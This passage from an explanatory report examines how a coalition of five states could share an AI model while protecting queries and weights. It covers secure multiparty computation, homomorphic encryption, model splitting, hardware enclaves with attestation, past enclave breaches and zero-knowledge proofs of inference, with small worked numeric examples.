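All of these times assume that B and C are honest but curious, also called *semi-honest*. A *malicious* party may do anything. In the multiplication above, C could report a final share of 6 instead of 5, and A would receive 7 as the product of 3 and 2 with no sign of an error. To prevent this, malicious-secure protocols usually attach a tag to every hidden number. The tag equals the number multiplied by a secret key that no single computer knows in full. Anyone who alters a share would also have to alter the tag to match, and cannot do that without the key. The tags at least double the data that the computers handle.

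*Private and Verifiable Outsourcing of Open-Weight LLM Inference* (Gupta, Katz and Miers, 2026) describes a protocol that avoids much of this overhead in one setting. A member sends a query to two servers, which may be malicious but must not collude. Neither server learns anything about the query, and the member can check the answer against information that the model's owner posts alongside the weights. In the paper's measurements, the protocol is about 11 to 14 times faster than SIGMA, which offers no such check, and gives the servers no work beyond the model's ordinary computation. A member needs 179 MB of local storage to use Llama 2-70B, which would take up 140 GB if the member stored the model itself.

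The protocol requires open weights, which means that both servers hold the whole model in readable form. If the five members let B and C run the servers, B and C could each run the model alone, for any purpose and without limit. If the members published the weights, only the machine time would be left to control jointly. A coalition that built its own model because it considers the model powerful will most likely refuse both options. The protocol is much more attractive for groups that want to share an existing open model, where only the question is secret.

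### Calculating on ciphertext

Homomorphic encryption needs only one computer, but it is slow. In a toy version with small numbers, A's key is a secret odd number, say 101. To encrypt a binary digit, A adds a small even number and a multiple of the key to it. A 1 could become 1 + 6 + 5×101 = 512 or 1 + 4 + 8×101 = 813. To decrypt, A divides by 101 and looks at the remainder, which is odd for a 1 and even for a 0.

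E receives 512 and 813 and multiplies them to get 416,256, without knowing what they stand for. A divides this by 101 and gets a remainder of 35, the product of the two ciphertexts' remainders, 7 and 5. A reads a 1, which is correct. E can also add the ciphertexts to get 1,325, which leaves a remainder of 12, so A reads a 0, the last binary digit of 1 + 1.

The small even numbers, known as noise, keep E from finding the key as a common divisor of the ciphertexts. They also grow with each multiplication, which limits how many E can do. If E multiplies its product by 813 once more, the remainder should be 35×5 = 175. But 175 is more than 101, so dividing by 101 leaves 74, and A reads 0 when the product of three ones should be 1.

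Craig Gentry showed in 2009 how to get past this limit. A also gives E an encrypted copy of A's decryption key. When the noise has grown too large, E uses this encrypted key to run the decryption procedure on the ciphertext. The result is still encrypted but has little noise. This step, called *bootstrapping*, is slow. Huang and colleagues cite several earlier studies in which it took up most of a machine-learning model's running time.

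Language-model systems mostly use a scheme called CKKS, which packs thousands of numbers into one ciphertext and tolerates small errors. E can add and multiply these numbers and shift their positions, but cannot calculate an exponential or divide. Programmers therefore replace such functions with polynomials that approximate them within a certain range. For example, 1 + *x* + *x*²/2 + *x*³/6 differs from the exponential of *x* by at most about 0.05 between −1 and 1, but at *x* = 5 it gives 39 instead of 148. A wider range requires a higher-degree polynomial, and therefore more multiplications and more bootstrapping.

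In Fan and colleagues' analysis, the degree needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the width of the range, so a few extreme values inside the model can slow the whole computation. Two techniques from earlier work narrow the range. A fixed public prefix before the query absorbs the largest values, and a rotation of the model's weights spreads the rest more evenly. Fan and colleagues then set the ranges using ordinary text from Wikipedia and the web, where the values were mostly alike, though some positions in the model deviated. Because no calibration covers every possible input, they added safety margins and checks for values outside the range. A's network configuration looks little like an encyclopedia article, so the members would do well to calibrate on documents like those they plan to send.

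### From 128 tokens to an encrypted chatbot

Homomorphic encryption has become much faster, mostly through better use of ordinary GPUs. Fan and colleagues ran Llama-3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, on an encrypted input of 128 tokens in 366 seconds on one Nvidia H100 GPU. An older packing method took 1,652 seconds on the same hardware. *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a compiler that divides the work among GPUs. It reports 94.5 seconds for the same model size and input length on one H100, and 25.3 seconds on eight. It also reports 24.6 seconds for BERT-Base on one A100, an older Nvidia chip. That is less than any long-distance MPC time in the table above, even when the MPC times exclude preparation, though Huang and colleagues used a different chip.

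Eight GPUs speed up a single query by less than four times because they have to exchange data, so members who can wait would do better to give each GPU its own query. If the time grew in proportion to input length, one H100 would take about 25 minutes to read a 2,000-token query, and reading all 5,000 daily queries would occupy about 86 H100s. Comparing every token with every other takes time that grows faster than input length, so 86 is likely too low. The estimate also covers only a small model reading the queries.

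Writing an answer raises a further difficulty. After each pass, the model produces a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the next token has to be picked from those scores. In most systems, the host returns the encrypted scores, and the member's computer decrypts them, picks a token, encrypts it and sends it back. A 500-token answer takes 500 such exchanges, which a ministry's computer could easily handle. *Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding* (Kanpak and Unat, 2026) instead has the host pick the tokens under encryption, so the member's computer isn't needed between tokens. With GPT-2 small, a model from 2019, each token took 544 seconds on one H100, down from 4,715 before the paper's optimisations. At that speed, a 500-token answer would take more than three days.

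The most advanced public demonstration so far is Bel-0, a chatbot from Belfort Labs, a company that grew out of a cryptography group at KU Leuven in Belgium. According to Volný's *Vznikla AI, která dokáže odpovídat na otázky, aniž by je přečetla* (2026), Belfort presented it on 30 November 2026 and based it on the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1. Clubic's *Ce chatbot chiffré peut répondre à vos questions*, citing WIRED, reports that Bel-0 writes about two words a second, compared with 140 for an ordinary model, and costs Belfort more than 600 times as much to run. It does not remember earlier questions and often makes mistakes. When a journalist asked for lunch places in one part of Brooklyn, it listed restaurants all over New York.

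Belfort can read every conversation in its public preview. Generating a user's keys takes about an hour, so the company used a single key for all visitors and stored it on its own server. Slow key generation is a small obstacle for the five members, because each would generate keys only once, keep the secret one at home and give E only the material it needs for calculating. Takvim's *Yapay zekaya yazdıklarınız artık size kalıyor* reports that Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, called Bel-0 a major technical achievement that is still too early for practical use.

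The members' answers come to 2.5 million tokens, or about 1.9 million words, a day. At two words a second, one copy of Bel-0 would need almost eleven days to write them, so the members would have to run eleven copies around the clock. If the press counted tokens as words, as it often does, they would need fifteen copies. Neither figure includes the time needed to read 10 million tokens of queries. With a cost factor of 600, the 5,000 queries would cost as much as 3 million unencrypted ones. A leading model also has many times more than 8 billion parameters, and the cost would rise accordingly. Belfort wants to build its own chips and hopes that by 2029 it can offer a service more efficient than running a model on one's own computer.

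Under homomorphic encryption, E still learns which member sent each query and when, and Fan and colleagues treat the input length and running time as public. They also assume a semi-honest server, so A would not notice if E swapped the model unless E had to prove which model it ran.

### Holding the model in shares

Secret sharing hides the model's numbers just as well as the query's. In the multiplication at the start of this section, neither B nor C had the model's number, which was 2. If the members split every weight this way, no member has the model or can run it without the others.

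MPC gives the members stronger joint control than storing the weights in pieces. In Forethought's design, each founding member holds a part of the encrypted weights, but someone has to put the parts together before the model can answer anything, and the data centre then has a complete copy. Under MPC the pieces are never put together. Every member whose computer holds a share has to take part in every answer, and can stop by switching its machine off. The quota needs almost no separate enforcement, since each computer can count the queries it works on and refuse A's 1,001st. E also cannot query the model without the others knowing. The drawback is that all of them can see when A is using the model.

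Homomorphic encryption can also give joint control, but the usual systems do not. In both Fan and colleagues' system and those that Huang and colleagues tested, the host holds the weights in readable form, so E, as host, could use the model freely. The members could instead encrypt the weights as well as the queries and split the decryption key among themselves. E would then have to multiply ciphertexts by ciphertexts throughout, which takes considerably more computation than multiplying them by plain numbers. In the simplest version, A would also have to encrypt its query under the joint key, so the members could together decrypt it.

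In *Scaling Shared Model Governance via Model Splitting*, Martic, Leike and colleagues (2018) looked for a way to get joint control with less computation. They were mainly concerned with training, for which they considered homomorphic encryption and MPC too slow. At the time, they put the extra computation per multiplication at more than 1,000 times for homomorphic encryption and more than 24 times for MPC. Their method gives different layers of the model to different parties. For example, Alice holds the first layer and Bob the others. Alice runs her layer on the input and sends Bob the result, and Bob completes the calculation. In training, he also sends back the corrections for her layer. Neither can use the model without the other, and the extra computation is minimal.

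The protection depends on how hard it is for Bob to rebuild Alice's layer, which Martic and colleagues call the *model completion* problem. They assume the attacker has all the training data and every weight except the missing ones. They measure difficulty as the amount of retraining needed to reach a given performance, divided by the amount of training originally needed to reach it. A value of 1 means the attacker might as well start from scratch, and a value near 0 means the missing part offers almost no protection.

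The experiments measured how much training a model needed to recover after one part of it was replaced with random numbers. They covered two image classifiers, AlexNet and ResNet50, and three systems that learn to play video games or to move through simulated mazes and rooms. The type and position of the missing weights mattered more than their number, which had little effect. In one of the game-playing systems, the lower layers were often harder to replace than the upper ones. The game-playing systems were harder to restore than the image classifiers, partly because the attacker did not have the experience that the trained system had gathered. ResNet50 was easier to restore than AlexNet. It has *residual* connections, which carry a layer's input past that layer to the next.

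These results are not very reassuring for a shared language model, since such models also have residual connections throughout. If the members built the model together, they would also have the training data. Martic and colleagues tried only four ways of retraining, so their measurements are upper limits on the difficulty, as they point out. A determined state could find a faster way. If the weights are secret-shared instead, a member with one share learns nothing about them, however much computing power it has.

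Model splitting also doesn't keep queries secret. Whoever holds the first layer receives A's text unencrypted, and those who hold later layers receive numbers calculated directly from it. So splitting could replace MPC only for a group whose members all accept that the others can read their questions.

### When the computing parties are states

All of MPC's protections depend on the non-collusion assumption. If B and C combine their shares, 8 and 5 become 3, and they can read the whole query, its answer and the weights. Malicious security does not prevent this, because it detects computers that send wrong numbers, and B and C can follow the protocol exactly and combine their shares afterwards without A noticing.

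As with two hosts that hold copies of an archive, the risk of a scandal may deter companies from pooling their shares, whereas allies that already share intelligence might do so routinely. Rivals are a better choice, because if they regularly pooled their shares, each would reveal its own queries to the other. But rivals also try to break into each other's computers, and if B's intelligence service can copy C's shares, it does not need C's consent. If B keeps its own shares and steals C's five years from now, it can still read the query, so C must delete its shares after each answer, and A has no way to check that it did.

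The computers also have to be independent in practice. If B and C both rent theirs from the same cloud company, that company holds both shares. Independence conflicts with speed, as Huang and colleagues note. The fast figures come from computers side by side, and it is difficult to guarantee that such computers do not collude if a single provider controls them. They therefore treat long-distance connections as the normal case. Putting the computers in two locked rooms in E's data centre would give the members the faster times from the table, but E would control the building.

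A doesn't have to trust the other members if it runs one of the computers itself. Suppose all five members hold shares, and it takes all five to recover a number. Then B, C, D and E can pool everything they have and still learn nothing about A's query, because they lack A's share. Nor can any four members rebuild the weights without the fifth. This arrangement suits mutually suspicious states best, but it is also the slowest and most fragile. Five computers have to exchange more data than two, the longest connection limits the speed, and any member can stop the AI for everyone by withdrawing its machine, perhaps during a crisis. The members also have to produce the triples jointly, since using a dealer would mean relying on the outsider they wanted to avoid.

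With Shamir's method, the members can instead let any three of the five run the model, but those three can then also read every query and rebuild the weights. The members face the same choice when they split the key of a homomorphic system. If three of the five are close allies, a threshold of three does not protect the other two from them.

Homomorphic encryption under a key that A alone holds is the only arrangement that keeps A's query safe from all four others without A having to take part in everyone else's computations. To use it, the members must let E keep the weights in readable form.

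## Sealed hardware at the host: enclaves and attestation

MPC and homomorphic encryption are slow because no single computer ever holds the query in readable form. An enclave holds the query in plain text inside the processor, where the model can work on it at almost normal speed. The chip's design is supposed to keep everyone else out, including the chip's owner. A's secrecy therefore depends on the chip, its software and the building where it stands, and E controls the building.

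### One query from start to finish

Suppose A's defence ministry again wants to send E the configuration of its network. Beforehand, the five members agree on a program, which includes the operating system, the software that runs the model, and all settings. Each member builds the program from the published source code and gets the same file, so all five know its hash.

1. E switches the machine on. A short program that the maker fixed in the chip hashes the next program, stores the result in a protected register and starts that program, which does the same for the one after it. The chip never overwrites the register. It hashes the old value together with the new one, so the final value, called the *measurement*, depends on every program and on the order in which they started.
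2. The agreed program runs in a *confidential virtual machine*. On an ordinary server, the software that manages virtual machines, the hypervisor, can read their memory. Here the processor encrypts everything it writes to the memory chips, under a key that stays in the processor, so E's hypervisor sees only ciphertext.
3. The GPU supplies a certificate of its own, signed with a key that its maker built in. The virtual machine checks it, and the two chips set up an encrypted connection.
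4. A's client, a program on the ministry's own computer, sends a fresh random number. E's machine returns a report containing the measurement, the version of the chip's built-in software, A's random number and the enclave's half of a key exchange, all signed by the processor. The random number shows A that E is not replaying an old report.
5. The client traces the signature back to the chip maker, compares the measurement with the agreed hash, and checks that the chip's software has no known flaws. If any check fails, it sends nothing.
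6. The client completes the key exchange, encrypts the query and sends it. E's network equipment forwards ciphertext that it cannot read.
7. The virtual machine decrypts the query and passes it to the GPU. It encrypts the answer, returns it and erases the key.

Hazy Research's *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025) describes a Stanford prototype of this procedure, built with an Nvidia H100 GPU and an AMD processor. The group built it because no ready-made code covered the whole path from a laptop to the GPU. Google Cloud now offers a software kit for the same exchange.

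A key exchange with small numbers shows why the fourth step matters most. Both sides know the numbers 5 and 23. The enclave picks a secret number, 15, raises 5 to that power, divides by 23 and keeps the remainder, 19. A picks 6 and gets 8 the same way. They exchange these remainders. A raises 19 to the power of 6, the enclave raises 8 to the power of 15, and after dividing by 23 both get a remainder of 2, which is their shared key. With numbers of realistic length, nobody knows a practical way to calculate the key from the two remainders E can see on the line.

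But E could instead intercept A's request and reply with its own number, and A would then share a key with E. A can rule this out only if the signed report includes the 19 alongside the measurement.

### What a measurement leaves out

A matching measurement proves that the agreed program started, but not necessarily with the agreed settings. Gloria Z (2026) explains this gap in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*. (TEE, short for trusted execution environment, is the industry's term for an enclave.) If the hash covers the program file but not the settings, E can start the agreed program in a mode that logs every query, and the measurement will still match. According to Gloria Z, the security firm Trail of Bits stressed such gaps as a source of weaknesses when it audited WhatsApp's private AI service.

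The measurement also describes the machine only at launch. If an intruder later exploits a flaw to take over the running program, the register still holds the expected value. The report covers only one virtual machine. E's hypervisor could start a second one beside it with different software, and neither could detect the other.

### The slowdown

Enclaves slow GPUs very little. In 2024, engineers at Phala, a company that rents out enclaves, measured the loss of speed on an H100 as below 7 per cent for most language-model queries and close to zero for large models and long texts. Nearly all of the loss came from moving data between the processor and the GPU, because the chips have to encrypt and decrypt it. A 2,000-token query is only about 8 KB when each token is sent as a four-byte number, so there is little to encrypt compared with the computing that follows. By comparison, the homomorphic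 chatbot Bel-0 costs more than 600 times as much to run as an ordinary model.

The figure comes from a vendor and describes a model that fits on one GPU. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by Anthropic and the AI security company Pattern Labs, puts the largest models at between hundreds of billions and a few trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, a model with a trillion parameters needs at least 13 H100s, which have 80 GB of memory each, and these GPUs exchange data constantly. The paper's design leaves the security of those connections out of scope, although they are an obvious place for a host that can open the cabinet to eavesdrop.

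### Services that companies run or plan

Apple introduced *Private Cloud Compute* in June 2024 for requests too demanding for a phone. Apple's devices send data only to machines that attest to running publicly listed software, according to the announcement quoted by Willison (2024), and Apple promised to release that software for inspection and record each version in a public log. Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024) praises much of the design but objects that Apple in effect owns the attestation keys. One company thus makes the chip, writes the software and vouches for both. The five members would be in the same position if E also manufactured the processors.

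OpenAI is at an earlier stage. On 25 November 2026 its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that a few customers were testing Private Inference, which isolates customer data while the model runs. The same package includes automated misuse checks meant to work without staff seeing the content. IT之家's *迈出“全民隐私智能”第一步* reports that OpenAI has not disclosed the technical design, the customers, a launch date or a price, and that it is still acquiring the hardware to expand. Outsiders cannot assess the design until OpenAI publishes it.

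Anthropic has published a design, but no product, that allows for AI chips without enclave support. *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (2025) proposes running a small program, the loader, in its own protected virtual machine. Only the loader decrypts queries and weights and passes them to the AI chip. The rest of the serving software, which changes often, handles ciphertext. The loader accepts only programs that Anthropic's build system has signed after several engineers have reviewed them. With this design, a coalition's auditors would have far less code to examine closely, and its members could demand five signatures instead of one company's. However, data travel unprotected between the loader and a chip without enclave support. Anthropic relies on its computing providers for the data centre's physical security, which in the running example would mean relying on E.

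Cohere, a Canadian AI company, comes closest to what the five members need. Its *Security Model*, the documentation for Model Vault Encrypted, lists Cohere, the cloud provider and the network as parties the customer does not have to trust. The customer still relies on the public build process, the published software and its own computer, and some low-level software from the hardware vendor and others is closed-source. According to Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer*, a separate service, Intel Trust Authority, checks the attestation. With an Intel processor, Intel therefore both makes the chip and checks its certificate. A coalition could run its own checking service, as the survey *Beyond Training* suggests, but it would still need Intel's list of genuine keys.

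### Two parties that approve each computation

None of these services gives several parties joint control over what the machine does. OpenMined, the privacy software group, tried such an arrangement with Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute. According to *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025), the institute wanted to test a model on biology questions without showing them to Anthropic, and Anthropic wanted to keep the model's weights from the institute.

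Both sides put their material into one enclave. The enclave ran only test code that both had approved, and it produced certificates to prove this. Either side could refuse any computation. Once the material was in place, the test took less than two hours.

The trial used public stand-ins, GPT-2 and an open set of biology questions, so neither side risked exposing secrets. Beers and Toner expect that the largest models will need significant engineering work but regard the basic research problems as solved. Their view holds for two parties who agree on a single test, as in the trial, where Anthropic could read the test code and knew what kind of questions to expect. The five members send 5,000 different queries a day, and B could not approve each of A's queries without reading it. The members would have to approve the program once and let it answer any query it receives.

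### Releasing the weights only to an approved machine

The members can enforce that approval through the key to the weights. E stores the model encrypted on its disks, and a separate computer, the key broker, holds the key. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe this kind of arrangement, and Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* reports a proposed standard for it, the Weight Custody Manifest from the confidential computing company OPAQUE. In 2023, the company Mithril Security and the non-profit Future of Life Institute explored how secure hardware could let a model's owner keep control of it on someone else's machine.

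Under OPAQUE's standard, the program in the enclave asks the broker for a single-use random number. It then sends back certificates from the processor and, where required, the GPU, which tie that number to the measurement and to a key the enclave has just generated. The broker checks the signatures, their age and whether the maker has withdrawn any certificate. If everything matches the conditions the model's builder signed, the broker encrypts the weight key so that only this enclave can decrypt it.

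OPAQUE says it ran the exchange on an H100 and on separate AMD and Intel servers. The public demonstration shows much less, because the broker and enclave are parts of one ordinary program and the certificates are artificial. The test suite's 91 checks test the protocol's logic but skip GPU signature verification.

The standard assumes one builder who sets the conditions, but five members can share that role. Anthropic mentions that other parties could validate the code and run independent key servers. The members could split the weight key into five pieces by Shamir's method, and each could keep one piece on a broker at home. When E starts a machine, the enclave requests the pieces from all five brokers. Each broker checks the measurement independently, so if E has changed a line of the program, the brokers of A, B, C and D withhold their pieces, and E cannot rebuild the key from its own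 piece alone.

The choice of threshold involves the same tradeoff as for shares of the model under MPC. Requiring all five pieces gives every member a veto over changes, while requiring only three would let three allies approve a new program without the other two.

If members consent only at launch, they cannot withdraw later, because the weights are already in the enclave. To allow withdrawal, the agreed program could erase the weights every night unless the brokers renew their approval. E cannot remove this instruction without changing the measurement. The same program could enforce the quota without showing anyone the queries.

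The scheme also stops E from running the model in a second virtual machine next to the approved one. E can start another machine, but without the key it has no model to run there. This protection holds only if the certificates are genuine. All five brokers check the same signature from the same chip maker, so a single successful forgery would deceive all of them.

### What has failed so far

In the past two years, enclave services have failed in several ways, most of which did not involve breaking the chip.

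| Case | Where the fault lay | What it exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Phala, June 2026 | Software: a management interface outside the enclaves | Possibly customers' stored secrets |
| Phala, November 2026 | Configuration: a server in a developer mode that bypassed the protection | Prompts on that server |
| NEAR AI, November 2026 | Software inside the enclave, plus a missing password | Possibly requests during processing |
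| Venice, reported November 2026 | Software: the design of the encryption | Answers, if an insider exploited it |
| WireTap and TEE.fail, 2025 | Hardware: the encryption of memory | The keys that sign attestations |

The November incident at Phala came to light through a broad test of AI hosting companies. Network Security Magazine's *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* reports that between July and November, researchers at the security firm Dragos sent about two million prompts containing fake passwords and links. Each fake existed in only one prompt, so anyone who used it had read that prompt. OpenRouter, which passes customers' prompts on to other providers, announced in *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) that it had dropped three of them, but did not name them. Miller (2026), in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*,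 writes that Phala was apparently one, and that its breached server was running in the developer mode. The intruder had also come in through a monitoring system outside the enclaves. Miller thinks a properly used enclave would have stopped the theft.

The members could plant such fakes in their own queries to test E. But the method catches only thieves who use what they steal, and an intelligence service that reads A's network plan has good reason not to use the passwords.

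Phala's *Security incident notice* (2026) reports that in the earlier Phala case, an attacker used the web interface where customers manage their enclaves to add a script to some virtual machines, and that the script may have read secrets after the machines decrypted them. A member that manages its enclave through a host's control panel also depends on the security of that panel.

NEAR AI (2026) reported that an intruder had exploited a flaw in SGLang, the open-source software it uses to run its models, and could have observed requests on one server on 8 November, including confidential ones. The Block's *NEAR AI says SGLang vulnerability exposed user account details in security breach* quotes the company as saying that confidential computing keeps out the operator and the host but does not protect against a flaw in the software inside the enclave. According to Miller, NEAR AI had set no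 password for SGLang's administrative functions, and a second flaw, in the company's own code, let the outside request reach them.

NEAR AI's code was public, and volunteers were reading it. The company teemoon had flagged the missing password in its reviews as early as August, but it missed the two flaws that, combined with it, allowed the break-in. Miller knows of only one professional audit of the software these services are built on, from 2025, and of no reward programme for finding flaws in them. Five states could pay for much better audits. But unlike a company, they would need every member with a veto to approve each repair, because a repair changes the measurement. Until they all approved, the AI would have to either run with a known flaw or stop.

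The fault at Venice, which resells access to models in other companies' enclaves, was in the key exchange. In the example with small numbers, the enclave's 19 is in a signed report, but A's 8 also needs protection. At Venice, the key that determined who could read the answer travelled outside the encryption, and Venice's own server rewrote that part of every message. An insider could have substituted his own key and read the answers. Miller reports no theft, but says that four volunteer reviews since March, including his own, had missed the flaw. E carries all of A's traffic, so it would be in the same position as Venice.

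In October 2025, two overlapping groups of researchers showed that someone with physical access to a server can extract its secrets by observing the traffic between the processor and its memory. The first attack, WireTap, recovered the key that signs attestations in SGX, an older Intel technology. Phala responded by giving up SGX and moving to newer Intel and Nvidia protections. Later that month, TEE.fail defeated the newer Intel protection and its AMD counterpart with equipment that cost less than $1,000. The attacks work because these processors always encrypt the same content at the same place in memory to the same ciphertext, so an observer can recognise repetitions. Encryption that varied the ciphertext would need extra memory and time, and a software update cannot add it to existing chips. Intel and AMD replied that their products are not meant to withstand physical attacks of this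 kind.

### The host is a state and owns the building

Companies that sell enclaves have in mind adversaries such as a dishonest administrator working over the network, or a single employee in the server room, whom cages and cameras can deter. Pattern Labs and Anthropic make the service provider responsible for protecting the hardware's signing key. In the running example, the provider is E, which also owns the cameras and may be giving the employee in the server room orders. Gloria Z counts extracting keys through physical access among the easier attacks in such a setting.

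E could use one extracted signing key to make an ordinary computer pose as an enclave. The computer would send A a report with the agreed measurement and a valid signature, and A's client would then send the ministry's network plan to E's intelligence service. The brokers would also send the computer their pieces of the weight key, which would give E a private copy of the model. Help Net Security notes that OPAQUE's standard has this limit, since a signature from a stolen key looks the same as a genuine one.

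The two losses differ in how long they last. If the enclaves create a fresh key for each session and erase it afterwards, a key that E extracts next year will not decrypt the queries that A sent this year, even if E recorded all the traffic. This is an advantage over MPC, where a host may keep its old shares. The weights have no such protection, because one successful attack gives E a permanent copy.

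E does not have to open a machine if it can influence the chip maker. The maker certifies the keys in its chips, and anyone who can get their own key certified can sign any measurement without having a chip. The US Department of Commerce's June 2026 order cutting off foreign users of Anthropic's models shows how quickly a government can direct a company in its territory. If the chip maker were secretly ordered to certify one more key, the other four members would see no sign of it.

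Some services try to route requests so that the operator cannot steer a particular user to a compromised machine. This works well when millions of people use thousands of servers, but a coalition is too small for it to work well. If E ran ten machines and tapped one, about 100 of A's 1,000 daily queries would pass through it by chance.

### Guards, neutral ground and several chip makers

The most direct defence is for the other members to watch the machines. Tapping a server's memory means opening the server, which a guard can see. Keeping one guard on duty around the clock takes 168 hours of work a week, or about five people allowing for leave and illness. If A, B, C and D each insist on their own guard, one post takes twenty people, whose wages are modest next to the price of a data centre. The members would also have to inspect the machines before installation, since E might already have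 altered them, and they would have to share control of the cameras and seals.

Guards cannot stop a state from taking over its own building. They can raise the alarm, after which the other members stop sending queries and their brokers refuse new keys. Joint guarding protects the model less well than the queries, because the machines still running contain the weights. The guards should therefore be able to cut the power, which makes the processor lose its memory key and leaves the weights on the disks and in the memory chips encrypted. E would try to prevent this, so the switch must work before soldiers reach the room.

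A neutral site puts the machines in a state that is not a member and has less interest in the queries. Treaties already make the premises of some international organisations inviolable, including those of CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva. Such a treaty binds the host state legally but does not physically stop its intelligence service, or a member's service working there undercover, from reaching the machines. The neutral state could also become more interested in the queries once it had five governments' secrets on its soil. Combining a neutral site with joint guards is considerably better than using either alone, because the host would have little to gain from expelling the guards.

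Neither measure helps against a compliant chip maker. Intel, AMD and Nvidia are all headquartered in the United States, and Gloria Z thinks it would likely be unacceptable to rely only on vendors from one country. Adding makers can make matters worse, because a query is usually in plain text first in an Intel or AMD processor and then in an Nvidia GPU, so E can read it by defeating either. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe an alternative in which only the GPU holds the key and the processor forwards ciphertext, so the query's privacy no longer depends on the processor's maker.

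Using several makers adds protection only if E must defeat all of them. The members could achieve this by splitting the query between two enclaves from different makers, ideally from different countries, and computing on the shares with MPC. Breaking one chip would then reveal only random-looking numbers, and two colluding hosts would have to break both chips to combine their shares. However, this would bring back MPC's traffic and waiting times, which enclaves were meant to avoid.

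Gloria Z puts more hope in open hardware. Projects such as OpenTitan and Caliptra publish designs for the security parts of chips, and some commercial products already use these designs. Members could then examine how a chip stores its keys instead of taking the maker's word for it. But A's engineers could not tell from the designs whether the factory had followed them when it made the chip in E's rack.

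## Proving that the agreed model gave the answer

With one stolen signing key, E could answer with any model and still present a valid certificate. Commercial hosts have a motive to cheat because smaller models cost less to run. A host state also has a motive to mislead. If A asks where an intruder could enter its network, an altered model could list every weak point except the one that E's intelligence service uses.

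The members cannot rule this out with test questions, because E could alter the model to behave normally on everything except A's brand of network equipment. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Trusting What You Cannot See*, object that such tests cover only known patterns of attack. Overcharging leaves no trace in the answer. Guo, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *IMMACULATE*, note that providers charge for hidden reasoning, text that a model writes for itself before it answers, which customers cannot see and so cannot count. If the members split the cost of the machines by tokens, E could inflate C's share by overstating the hidden reasoning used for C's queries.

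A zero-knowledge proof of inference (running a trained model) closes these gaps without relying on a chip maker. With each answer, E sends a proof that the agreed weights produced it.

### Turning the model into equations

Peng, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning*, describe the usual arrangement. E holds the weights *θ*, A sends the query *x*, and E returns the answer *y* with a proof that

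*f*(*x*, *θ*) − *y* = 0,

where *f* is the model. A knows *x* and *y* and learns nothing about *θ*.

E begins by publishing a commitment to the weights, and the members record this commitment in their treaty. Many systems use a commitment that also lets E prove that the committed numbers, multiplied by given factors, add up to a certain value, without revealing any of them. The proof ties every answer to these weights, but it doesn't show whether the model is good or unbiased.

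E then rewrites the model as equations between whole numbers, because proof systems handle additions and multiplications of whole numbers. It multiplies each weight by a fixed scale and rounds the result. Some other operations become easy when the proof only has to confirm a result instead of calculating it. For example, to show that 7 is the square root of 50, rounded down, the proof only has to check that 7×7 is at most 50 and 8×8 is more than 50. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (Wang, 2025) uses this method for normalisation, a step that rescales the numbers belonging to each token.

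### Checking a matrix product without repeating it

Most of the equations concern matrix products. Suppose A's query supplies the matrix *X*, the model supplies the weights *W*, and E claims that their product is *Y*:

| | *X* (query) | *W* (weights) | *Y* (claimed product) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 1, 2 | 5, 6 | 19, 22 |
| Row 2 | 3, 4 | 7, 8 | 43, 50 |

A can check *Y* with the sumcheck protocol, which dates from the early 1990s, although A does not know *W*.

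1. Once E has fixed *Y*, A picks two random numbers, say 2 and 3. The 2 tells it to mix the rows of *Y* in the proportions −1 and 2 (that is, 1 − 2 and 2), which gives 67 and 78. The 3 tells it to mix these two numbers in the proportions −2 and 3, which gives 100.
2. Mixing the rows of *X* in the same way gives 5 and 6, and mixing the columns of *W* gives 8 and 10. If *Y* is correct, 5×8 + 6×10 must equal 100. It does, but A cannot calculate the 8 and the 10.
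3. E draws a straight line through each pair. The line 5 + *k* gives 5 at *k* = 0 and 6 at *k* = 1, and the line 8 + 2*k* gives 8 and 10. E sends A the product of the two lines, 40 + 18*k* + 2*k*². A confirms that its values at 0 and 1, which are 40 and 60, add up to 100.
4. A picks a third random number, say *k* = 4. E's formula gives 144 there. A can work out from *X* that the first line gives 9, so the second must give 16. E proves from its commitment that the weights, mixed in the matching proportions, do give 16.

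Now suppose E secretly replaced the 5 in *W* with a 4. Its product then has 18 and 40 in the first column, and A's mixture of *Y* comes to 110. To pass the third step, E needs a formula whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 110, such as 50 + 10*k*. At *k* = 4 this gives 90, so E would have to prove that the committed weights give 10, when they give 16. E goes undetected only if A happens to pick a value of *k* at which the false and true formulas agree, which here means 1 or −5. Real systems draw the random numbers from such a large range that this has practically no chance of happening.

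Each round halves the number of terms in the sum, so with 4,096 columns instead of two, twelve rounds are enough. In a model's later layers, *X* is a hidden intermediate result, so A cannot calculate the 9. E has to justify it by a sumcheck on the layer before, and so on back to the query. Peng and colleagues note that this layer-by-layer method suits neural networks well. Formulas like 40 + 18*k* + 2*k*² would reveal something about the weights, so E adds random terms that cancel out in the check.

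A does not have to be online while E makes the proof. E can compute each "random" number by hashing everything it has sent so far. E cannot control these numbers, because any change to its earlier messages changes the hash. The proof is then a file that A can check at any time.

Wang uses a related random mixture. For the product of an *a* by *n* matrix and an *n* by *b* matrix, it reduces the number of equations from about *a·n·b* to *a·n* + *n·b*. For a 2,000-token query and a weight matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, that is 25 million equations instead of 34 billion. E can also reuse the part of the proof that concerns the weights.

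### Lookup tables for the remaining steps

Softmax needs exponentials, which do not reduce to a few multiplications. The members can agree on a table of inputs and outputs for the exponential, and E proves that every pair it used appears in the table.

Take a table of exponentials rounded to whole numbers, in which 0 gives 1, 1 gives 3, 2 gives 7 and 3 gives 20. E used it three times, for the inputs 1, 3 and 1. A picks a random number, say 10, and turns each pair into input + 10 × output. The table becomes 10, 31, 72 and 203, and E's three uses become 31, 203 and 31. E states that it used 31 twice and 203 once, and A tests at another random number *v* whether

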